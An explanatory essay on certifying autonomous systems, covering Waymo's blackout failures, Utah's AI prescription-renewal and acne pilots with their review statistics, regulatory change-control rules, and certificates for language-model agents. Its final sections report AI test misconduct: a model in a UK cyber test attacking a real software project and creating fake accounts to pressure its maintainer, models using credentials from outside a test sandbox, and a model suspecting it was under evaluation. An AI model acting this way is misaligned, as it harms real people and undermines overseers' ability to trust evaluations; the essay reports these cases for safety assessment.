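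A blackout puts every car into unfamiliar conditions at once, so they all become more likely to request help at the same time. This distribution shift exhausts the reserve just when the cars need it. The bound on how far a certified failure rate carries over still applies, but only if a "situation" includes the number of other cars already waiting, which stays near zero in a test of a few cars.

The real queue may have been worse than a staff shortage alone would have caused. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written within days of the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require answering particular cars first. He speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays spiral. If the power cut had also brought down the wireless networks, the cars would have received no remote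 help at all.

Smith also sees a weakness in the industry's idea of a safe stop. California's rules use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a car should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The definition doesn't require the car to leave the traffic lane, though other rules call for companies to describe how a failing car would do so where feasible. A car stopped in a junction may be unlikely to crash but still block an ambulance. Smith has argued for four years that the engineering standard behind the term needs a stricter minimum.

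### Waymo's changes

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its main change was a system for marking a region as blacked out, so that cars there can attribute dark signals to the outage and send fewer requests. The last row of the table shows how much this can help. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests, gave its hotline staff more training, and set up a way of ranking problems by urgency.

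When the cars send the assistants fewer requests, the policy decides more cases without review. That is reasonable if the assistants nearly always told the cars to go ahead, but in its answers to the CPUC about the blackout, Waymo didn't say how often they told a car to wait.

The change also applies only to dark signals, and other events can strand many cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. In November, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm, a precaution that works whatever the cause of mass requests, and then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. as streets flooded. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according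 to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

### What the regulators did

The DMV was already drafting new rules when the blackout happened, and several of the rules it adopted in April 2026 address the same problems. Since July, companies have had to certify that staff who know the car's situation answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. They must also direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. A company can meet the 30-second limit with few staff on a quiet day, so how much the limit helps in a blackout depends on whether anyone checks compliance during a surge of calls.

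In May, the CPUC asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams and its communications with riders, and in August the CPUC let it expand its service. Citing the blackout, San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The CPUC's staff ruled the protest outside the scope of their review, in part because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the roads. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported in July on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

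The DMV took its strongest action over a different problem. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an imminent hazard. Three of them had driven into an active construction zone on 5 November, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic the next day, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the latest construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The order removed freeways from the cars' approved operating conditions but let them continue on ordinary streets. It will stay in force until Waymo shows that its fixes work.

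### Preparing for an earthquake

Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that after such a poor response to a blackout, regulators would be derelict if they didn't require some proof that operators can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, damage roads and phone networks, and occupy every ambulance in the city. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue example supports this, since a larger fleet can look well staffed on ordinary days while having fewer spare staff per car. Cummings also wants operators to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

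An operator could reply that nobody can list every rare event in advance. Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge, and the DMV's own rules mention "unknown unsafe scenarios". No company could earn a permit that required a complete list, and keeping the cars off the road would mean more crashes if they are safer than human drivers. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

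This record is a good reason to keep the taxis running in ordinary conditions, but it contains almost no information about emergencies. If each of the 829 cars drove 100 miles on the day of the blackout, the fleet covered about 83,000 miles, less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million driverless miles Waymo reported at the time. Even a disastrous day would therefore hardly change the average. The figures also leave out delayed ambulances, because those aren't crashes.

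Koopman's proposal also doesn't need a complete list of events, because different events can have similar effects on a fleet. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover drastic changes to the roads, lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and streets blocked by the cars. A regulator could test for these effects, for example by requiring an operator to show what its cars would do if a fifth of them requested help within ten minutes while half the remote staff were unreachable. California already requires a company's safety case to explain how the company tests its incident response plans, for instance through simulations or drills. However, the state's deployment rules don't specify a surge of help requests that every operator must show it can handle.

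## AI prescribing in Utah, from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample

Utah is testing a more gradual way to certify an agent, using software that prescribes medicine. At first, doctors must approve every prescription the software proposes before it goes to the pharmacy. Later they check every prescription after it has gone to the pharmacy, and finally they check only a sample. The early reviews protect patients and produce the evidence for reducing review.

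Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office signed its first medical agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026.

### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, limits what the AI system can do. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. An attached list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including common medicines for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma.

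The list excludes controlled substances (drugs under special legal restrictions, such as opioids), injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Despite the last exclusion, the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which, according to the memorandum, a recent kidney test is relevant. The Office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache medicines, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

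A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system matches the names and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed.
3. It asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
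4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.

The system must escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, other information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor. If the system can't read the label or match the name, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support. Turning the patient away is a false rejection if the prescription is genuine.

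### Three phases of review

| Phase in the signed agreement | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In Phase 3, the company must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year. A language model checks every conversation throughout, so some review of individual actions continues in Phase 3, mostly by machine.

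The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no minimum results the system must achieve. As signed, it counted 250 patients in total for Phase 1. The Office later changed the rule so that each group of medicines leaves Phase 1 separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the Office's approval. Press reports of 250 cases per type of drug reflect this amendment.

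The pilot has progressed slowly. It was still in Phase 1 seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's first twelve months ended in October 2026, and the pilot needs a new decision by the Office to continue past that date.

Gradually reducing review has two advantages over testing in advance. Collecting the evidence takes little extra work, because the test cases are real requests that a doctor would have had to review anyway. The certified distribution also starts out close to the distribution of later requests, because the cases come from actual use. It may not stay close, though, because the Office acknowledges that early users chose to take part and may differ from other patients in unknown ways.

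### What 250 or 1,250 clean cases establish

Statisticians call the 3/n bound on a failure rate after n clean tests the rule of three. To derive it, suppose the system makes a dangerous error in a proportion p of its renewals. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

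The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 250 cases without an error, the bound is 3/250 = 1.2%. After 1,250, it is 0.24%. At 10,000 renewals a month, these bounds would still allow up to 120 and 24 dangerous errors a month, respectively.

The calculation assumes that doctors recognise every error. If they recognise only half, 250 cases with no recognised errors support a bound of about 2.4%, and 1,250 support 0.48%. The bound for 1,250 cases also assumes that the same version of the system handled them all.

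The bound applies to the average error rate over all renewals, so a less common drug can still have a high error rate. If blood thinners made up 4% of requests, the first 250 cases would include about ten blood-thinner renewals. Ten renewals without an error show only that the error rate for these drugs is below 26%. Under the original rule, blood thinners could have moved to Phase 2 on that evidence.

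The amended rule largely fixes this problem. With 250 clean prescriptions in each group, the 1.2% bound holds for each group separately. The original list sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, doctors will approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of about 250. Groups with few requests will stay under full review longest, which makes sense because there is the least evidence about them.

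The amendment also switched from counting patients to counting prescriptions, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Ten renewals for one patient all depend on the same medical history, so they provide less evidence than one renewal for each of ten patients.

### What a monthly sample misses

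Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals in a month with an error rate of 0.5%, so five are wrong. Doctors review a random 10%. The chance that all five errors fall outside the sample is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996 ≈ 0.59.

In most months, therefore, the doctors would see no errors at all.

| Share reviewed | Renewals reviewed out of 1,000 | Chance of missing all five errors |
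|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 77% |
| 10% | 100 | 59% |
| 20% | 200 | 33% |
| 45% | 450 | 5% |

Repeated samples eventually reveal a steady problem. If reviewers check 10% of renewals each month, they find the first error after an average of 2.4 months, by which time the system has issued about 12 faulty renewals. A patient may also have taken the wrong medicine for weeks before anyone reviews the case.

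The number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. If the service grows to 10,000 renewals a month at the same error rate, a 10% sample contains 1,000 cases and has a 0.5% chance of missing all 50 errors. But growth doesn't make it much easier to catch a fault that affects only a few patients. If an update causes five errors a month with one rarely used drug, a 10% sample misses all of them more than half the time.

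Doctors can find such errors with the same amount of work by choosing the sample according to risk. If all five errors were among 100 renewals for blood thinners, doctors who used their month's 100 reviews on those renewals would see all five. Some of the sample should still be random, because nobody knows in advance where all the errors will be. The agreement calls for "a structured sampling approach" but doesn't specify how to choose the cases.

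### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. In total, one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system had recommended it.

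| Out of every 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither doctor found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| **System escalated to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor found the escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, and the company benefits from high agreement. The Office has since started an independent review.

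The 97% figure is also higher than a fair second opinion would give, because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated. That review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the second doctor had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, and had wanted more information in 5% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the system in only about 622 of 720 cases, or 86%.

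Doctors don't always agree with each other, however, so 100% agreement isn't a realistic target. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but the system's disagreements with doctors could still be more dangerous than doctors' disagreements with each other. Two doctors might differ over whether a blood test is due this month or next, while the system might overlook a dangerous drug interaction. The company therefore also rated the risk posed by each disagreement. About three months into the pilot, the ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

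Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. If it had 250 requests, for example, the system would have recommended 180 renewals, and neither doctor would have agreed with about five of them. Five out of 180 is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%.

The results also show how much work Phase 3 could save. Doctors would still handle all 280 escalated cases out of every 1,000, plus 72 of the 720 renewals if they sampled 10%. That makes 352 cases, so their work would fall by about 65%, or slightly less if escalated cases take longer than routine ones. Their work could fall by more than 90% only if the system escalated almost nothing. Escalated cases can also pile up, as Waymo's requests did in the San Francisco blackout. A patient who waits too long may run out of medicine.

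### Agreement with doctors and the health of patients

Surescripts records what a pharmacy dispensed. A full health record can also contain blood tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. Doctronic's system asks patients about these, but a patient may not know the answers.

The reviewing doctors in the pilot judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the system had gathered, so their agreement rate can't measure errors caused by information the system failed to gather. Suppose two patients take the same drug, have identical dispensing records and give identical answers, but one has developed kidney disease without knowing it. The system gives both the same recommendation, and a doctor who sees only what the system collected will probably agree in both cases, even though renewal is dangerous for the patient with kidney disease.

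Disagreement between the AI and a doctor doesn't always mean harm to the patient. A doctor may reasonably ask for a blood test before renewing a blood-pressure drug, and the patient may then go without the drug for weeks. The Office's memorandum cites estimates that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States result from patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. If easier renewals prevented some of those deaths, a system that made slightly more errors than doctors might still do more good than harm.

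Only patient outcomes, such as missed doses, drug reactions and hospital admissions, can settle this. By about the third month, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Even 1,250 patients would be too few to detect some important differences. Suppose serious reactions follow one in 1,000 renewals by doctors and two in 1,000 by the system (invented rates). If each patient had one renewal, 1,250 patients would have an average of 1.25 reactions under doctors and 2.5 under the system. There would still be a 29% chance of at most one reaction among all the system's patients.

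Much of the doctors' opposition concerns the purpose of a renewal. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient, and warned that without that reassessment people may stay on outdated or inferior treatments for months or years.

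The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). (DOPL is the state's Division of Professional Licensing, and OAIP is the Office.) The state replied that a doctor was approving every renewal in Phase 1, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. The first point is a good answer to the call for immediate suspension, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to later phases, when no doctor will look at most renewals before patients take the medicine.

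The Office gave a fuller answer in its memorandum two weeks later. It said that ordinary renewals often involve little reassessment, because a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without examining each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already issue a short emergency refill from their own records. But the Office conceded that emergency doctors and pharmacists see the patient in person, and that missing information matters most for long-term illnesses, which the pilot is meant to cover.

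The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video visit, without requiring either. It reasoned that a requirement would exclude many people who lack a regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of Utah adults. It also argued that the medicines for which full records matter most were already off the drug list. That argument is hard to reconcile with the safeguards it proposed in the same memorandum for drugs still on the list. For example, before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the system would have to ask about bleeding and recent or planned surgery, and escalate the case if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

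The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board to express concern and ask it to push for strong safeguards.

### Nolla Health's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system start treatments for the first time. Nolla Health's app scores the severity of acne from photographs of a patient's face, considers the patient's medical history, and chooses among eight topical medicines, such as creams and gels. The app itself decides that the patient needs a drug, whereas Doctronic's system relies on a doctor's earlier decision. Because of this extra responsibility, the state allowed only low-risk drugs. Their most common side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times (cited in HealthDay, 2026).

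The app must also block a request or hand it to a doctor under certain conditions, called hard stops. These include pregnancy, breastfeeding, severe acne and being under 18. A rule such as "no patients under 18" is easier to check than a general instruction to escalate complex cases.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Start and renew acne treatments |
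| Medicines | About 190 | 8 |
| Review before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per group | First 100 patients, by two doctors |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Final sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | At least 95% |
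| Other pass mark | None stated | No missed hard stops |

Nolla must meet both pass marks and get the Office's approval before it can advance at 100 or 500 patients, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains. HealthDay reports that two other new pilots, one for renewals and one for physical therapy, need that approval in writing. A severe adverse event in such a pilot returns the system to full review by doctors. Nolla met the medical board before launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

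A numerical pass mark prevents the company and the state from deciding afterwards what counts as good enough, but someone still has to define agreement. Doctronic's system would fail a 95% test if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91%) and pass if either doctor's approval were enough (97%). Legion Health, which is testing renewals of psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's system would miss both of those thresholds by either measure.

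Meeting the 95% threshold is also weak evidence with only 100 patients, because Nolla could pass with five disagreements, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test the rule against missed hard stops. If ten of the first 100 patients are pregnant or otherwise ineligible, catching all ten shows only that the app misses fewer than 26% of such patients. If 50 of the first 500 are ineligible, catching all of them lowers that bound to 5.8%. Testers could get better evidence faster by submitting hundreds of simulated patients who should each trigger a hard stop, though simulated patients may be easier to recognise than real ones.

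### Changes to the system after approval

The evidence from 1,250 reviewed patients applies to the version that treated them. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, and allows the company to use clinical outcomes in training. Changes to the company's proposal require written approval, but a retrained model could make different decisions while following the same proposal. The agreement does not require new versions to pass a test.

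Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, calls this danger "scope creep" in a JAMA Health Forum commentary described by TechTarget. Once an institution has accepted an AI system, she warns, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the original version received. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a prescribing error injures a patient. In May, the Office proposed removing a clause in the company's terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

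Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases where it had been overly cautious. The Office has said that it welcomes caution in a new system and isn't in a hurry to reduce it. Pavelle hopes to add injectable medicines once the system has proved safe.

The five-month figures show why such tuning needs a new test. Out of every 1,000 requests, the system escalated 280, and doctors thought 87 of those escalations unnecessary. If a tuned system approved exactly those 87, patients would get their medicine sooner and doctors would have less to do. But if it approved a third of the escalated cases at random, it would approve about 93, including about 64 that doctors thought were appropriate to escalate. The earlier agreement rate of 91% wouldn't reveal the difference, because it came only from cases that the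 old version approved.

Repeating Phases 1 and 2 after every update would be safe but slow. A company that had 1,000 patients a month and updated its system monthly would never complete the 1,250 reviews needed to reach Phase 3.

### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, has a procedure for this problem. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one. Utah's agreements contain no comparable procedure, though they don't affect the FDA's authority over medical software.

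In guidance that it completed in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version against fixed criteria, and release and monitor it
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

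A plan for a renewal system might let the company retrain the part that decides which cases to escalate, but only for drugs already on the list. Outside doctors with access to full health records would select 3,000 cases in which renewal would be dangerous. The new version would replace the old one only if it escalated all 3,000, which would support the claim that it misses at most 0.1% of such cases. Adding injectables or starting new treatments would require a new application.

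The FDA in this arrangement certifies a limited set of possible policies along with the procedure for choosing among them, and the manufacturer then acts as the checker for each update. This saves work if the manufacturer updates often, but the procedure has to be strict enough for repeated use. A version that misses exactly 0.1% of dangerous cases has a 5% chance of passing the test above by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is

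1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The plan can correct for this by allowing fewer attempts or requiring a harder test. To keep the total chance of passing by luck at 5% or below over 20 attempts, each version's chance must be at most 0.25%. That takes about 6,000 clean cases per test, twice as many as before. Reusing the same cases would take less work, but the company might gradually fit its system to those cases without making it safer for other patients.

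A change control plan works best for changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance, such as retraining on more data. It is much less useful for an agent that redesigns itself, because neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can list the possible results.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. A provider must have such a system assessed before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

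Under this rule, a provider could retrain a renewal system within limits set out at the start without a new assessment, but letting the system start new treatments would require one, because that changes its purpose. Like the FDA's rule, it benefits providers who plan their updates. It can involve less outside scrutiny than the FDA's, because providers of many high-risk systems carry out their own assessments, but an independent body generally has to check medical devices above the lowest risk class.

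The EU has postponed these obligations, as its negotiators agreed in May 2026. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most high-risk systems already on the market by the new dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a major update could make an older system subject to assessment for the first time.

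## Testing a language-model agent before release

Rules on substantial modifications assume that everyone agrees what system was assessed. Defining that system takes some care for a language-model agent, because the agent's policy depends on its model, instructions and tools, the memory it carries over from earlier work, and the software connecting these parts. A certificate therefore has to cover the combination.

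The same model can become two products. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A fault can also lie entirely outside the model. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names dropped the accent marks (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*).

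The surrounding software even affects what information the model has about its task. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary contains a mistake, the model may act on it for hours. A developer who changes how the software writes these summaries therefore changes the policy, even if the model, instructions and tools stay the same.

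### A certificate for business agents

Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate for agents in regulated industries. They start from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, terms and regulations, and derive an envelope with five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩.

For an agent that looks for money laundering at a US financial company, the parts are:

- **Π, permitted actions:** flag a suspicious transaction, file two kinds of official report, or escalate, but not approve loans or make trades
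- **Σ, subject areas:** money laundering, customer identity and sanctions
- **Φ, safety properties:** rules that must hold in every run, such as never telling customers that the company has reported them
- **Γ, regulations:** the legal rules that limit the agent's decisions
- **Λ, autonomy level:** from 0, where a person approves every action, to 3, where the agent acts alone within its envelope and reports afterwards. This agent is at level 2, so it acts within limits and escalates when unsure.

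A run complies with the envelope if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the subject areas and satisfies all the safety properties and regulations.

A program then uses the ontology to write test scenarios. For each regulation, it writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. For numerical limits, such as the $10,000 threshold for reporting transactions, it adds cases just above and below the limit. It also writes attempts to trick the agent into misusing each permitted action. A language model judges the agent's responses.

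The resulting certificate has six parts:

C = ⟨E, S, R, V, t, sig⟩.

The certificate contains the envelope, the scenarios, the results, the verdict, the time and a digital signature. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios gets approval, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a senior person's consent, and the system blocks any agent below 80%. The signature ties the certificate to one version of the code, the model and the ontology, so a change to any of them voids it. The certificate also expires after a fixed time. Higher autonomy levels require more scenarios and a higher pass mark.

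The safety properties in the envelope must hold in every run, but an agent that fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios is still approved, even if it told a customer about a confidential report in all 50. A separate rule that no run may break a safety property, like the hard stops in Nolla's acne pilot, would fix this. The signature also doesn't cover changes outside the code, model and ontology, such as a new version of a tool on another company's server.

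Tuan and Sanyal require the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, and they measured how close a test writer could come to this in an experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 60 test suites of 30 scenarios each for five combinations of industry and country. The researchers compared the suites with 25 legal requirements per combination and ran them on agents with planted faults.

| What the test writer received | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected |
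|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Types of user and categories of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

In coverage, the structured ontology clearly beat only the method based on types of user. Its lead over the other two methods could be due to chance, as could the differences in fault detection. Even the best average coverage was 48%, or about 12 of 25 requirements, so an agent could pass every scenario in such a suite without being tested on the other 13.

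These results measure the quality of the test suites, not the safety of any agent. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal call the thresholds illustrative because nobody has compared them with accident rates in actual use. They also disclose that the same person designed the ontology and the list of legal requirements, and that Tuan founded the company developing the platform.

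### Permission that shrinks and recovers

A certificate of this type leaves the agent's permissions unchanged until the certificate expires or a new version of the agent voids it. Shajari proposes adjusting permissions while the agent works. The owner sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do, and the system grants only as much of that authority as the currently applicable evidence justifies. In a market crash, a trading agent might be limited to smaller positions or to making recommendations. It can regain its authority when conditions return to those of its evaluation. An agent that rewrites its own instructions doesn't automatically keep its authority.

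In Shajari's scheme, each change in the agent's authority gets a new number, called an epoch. Suppose the system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. A program that treated everything in the queue as approved would still send the order. Shajari's final gateway compares the two numbers and rejects the order, and the agent must request approval again.

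Comparing two numbers takes almost no work per action. Recording which conditions each piece of evidence depends on takes more, and an unrecorded condition can't trigger a reduction. Shajari tested the scheme only on simulated trading, to confirm that the software followed its rules.

Both proposals need tests that predict how an agent will behave in use. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models show how difficult such tests can be to interpret.

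### An agent that left its test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It was meant to act only within that network, but no boundary kept it there. AISI had left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

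AISI's researchers then replayed the incident without internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They stopped the record just before the model submitted the code. They then edited the model's summary of its work so far, making up to 16 additions that indicated the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

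But with about four or more additions, the model usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether attacking would harm a real person and fall outside the task. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm. An examiner therefore can't certify an agent by asking it which actions would be wrong.

The model's explanations were unreliable too. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers often use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They suspect that training to complete tasks biased the model's reasoning, but they didn't have enough information about its training to confirm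 this.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from the same starting point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

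| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
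| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

If certification depended only on the middle column, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would get the same result. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so it might not stop if the target were easier or its skills improved.

### From 39% to 3.1%

Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested its models for misconduct by placing them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

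The 3.1% measures how often the model exploited the weakness in the test sandbox, not how often it misbehaves in ordinary work, where sandboxes are supposed to have no such weakness. If, hypothetically, one ordinary task in 1,000 had a similar weakness and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would exploit the weakness in about 31 of every million tasks.

That calculation depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a UK government test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended.

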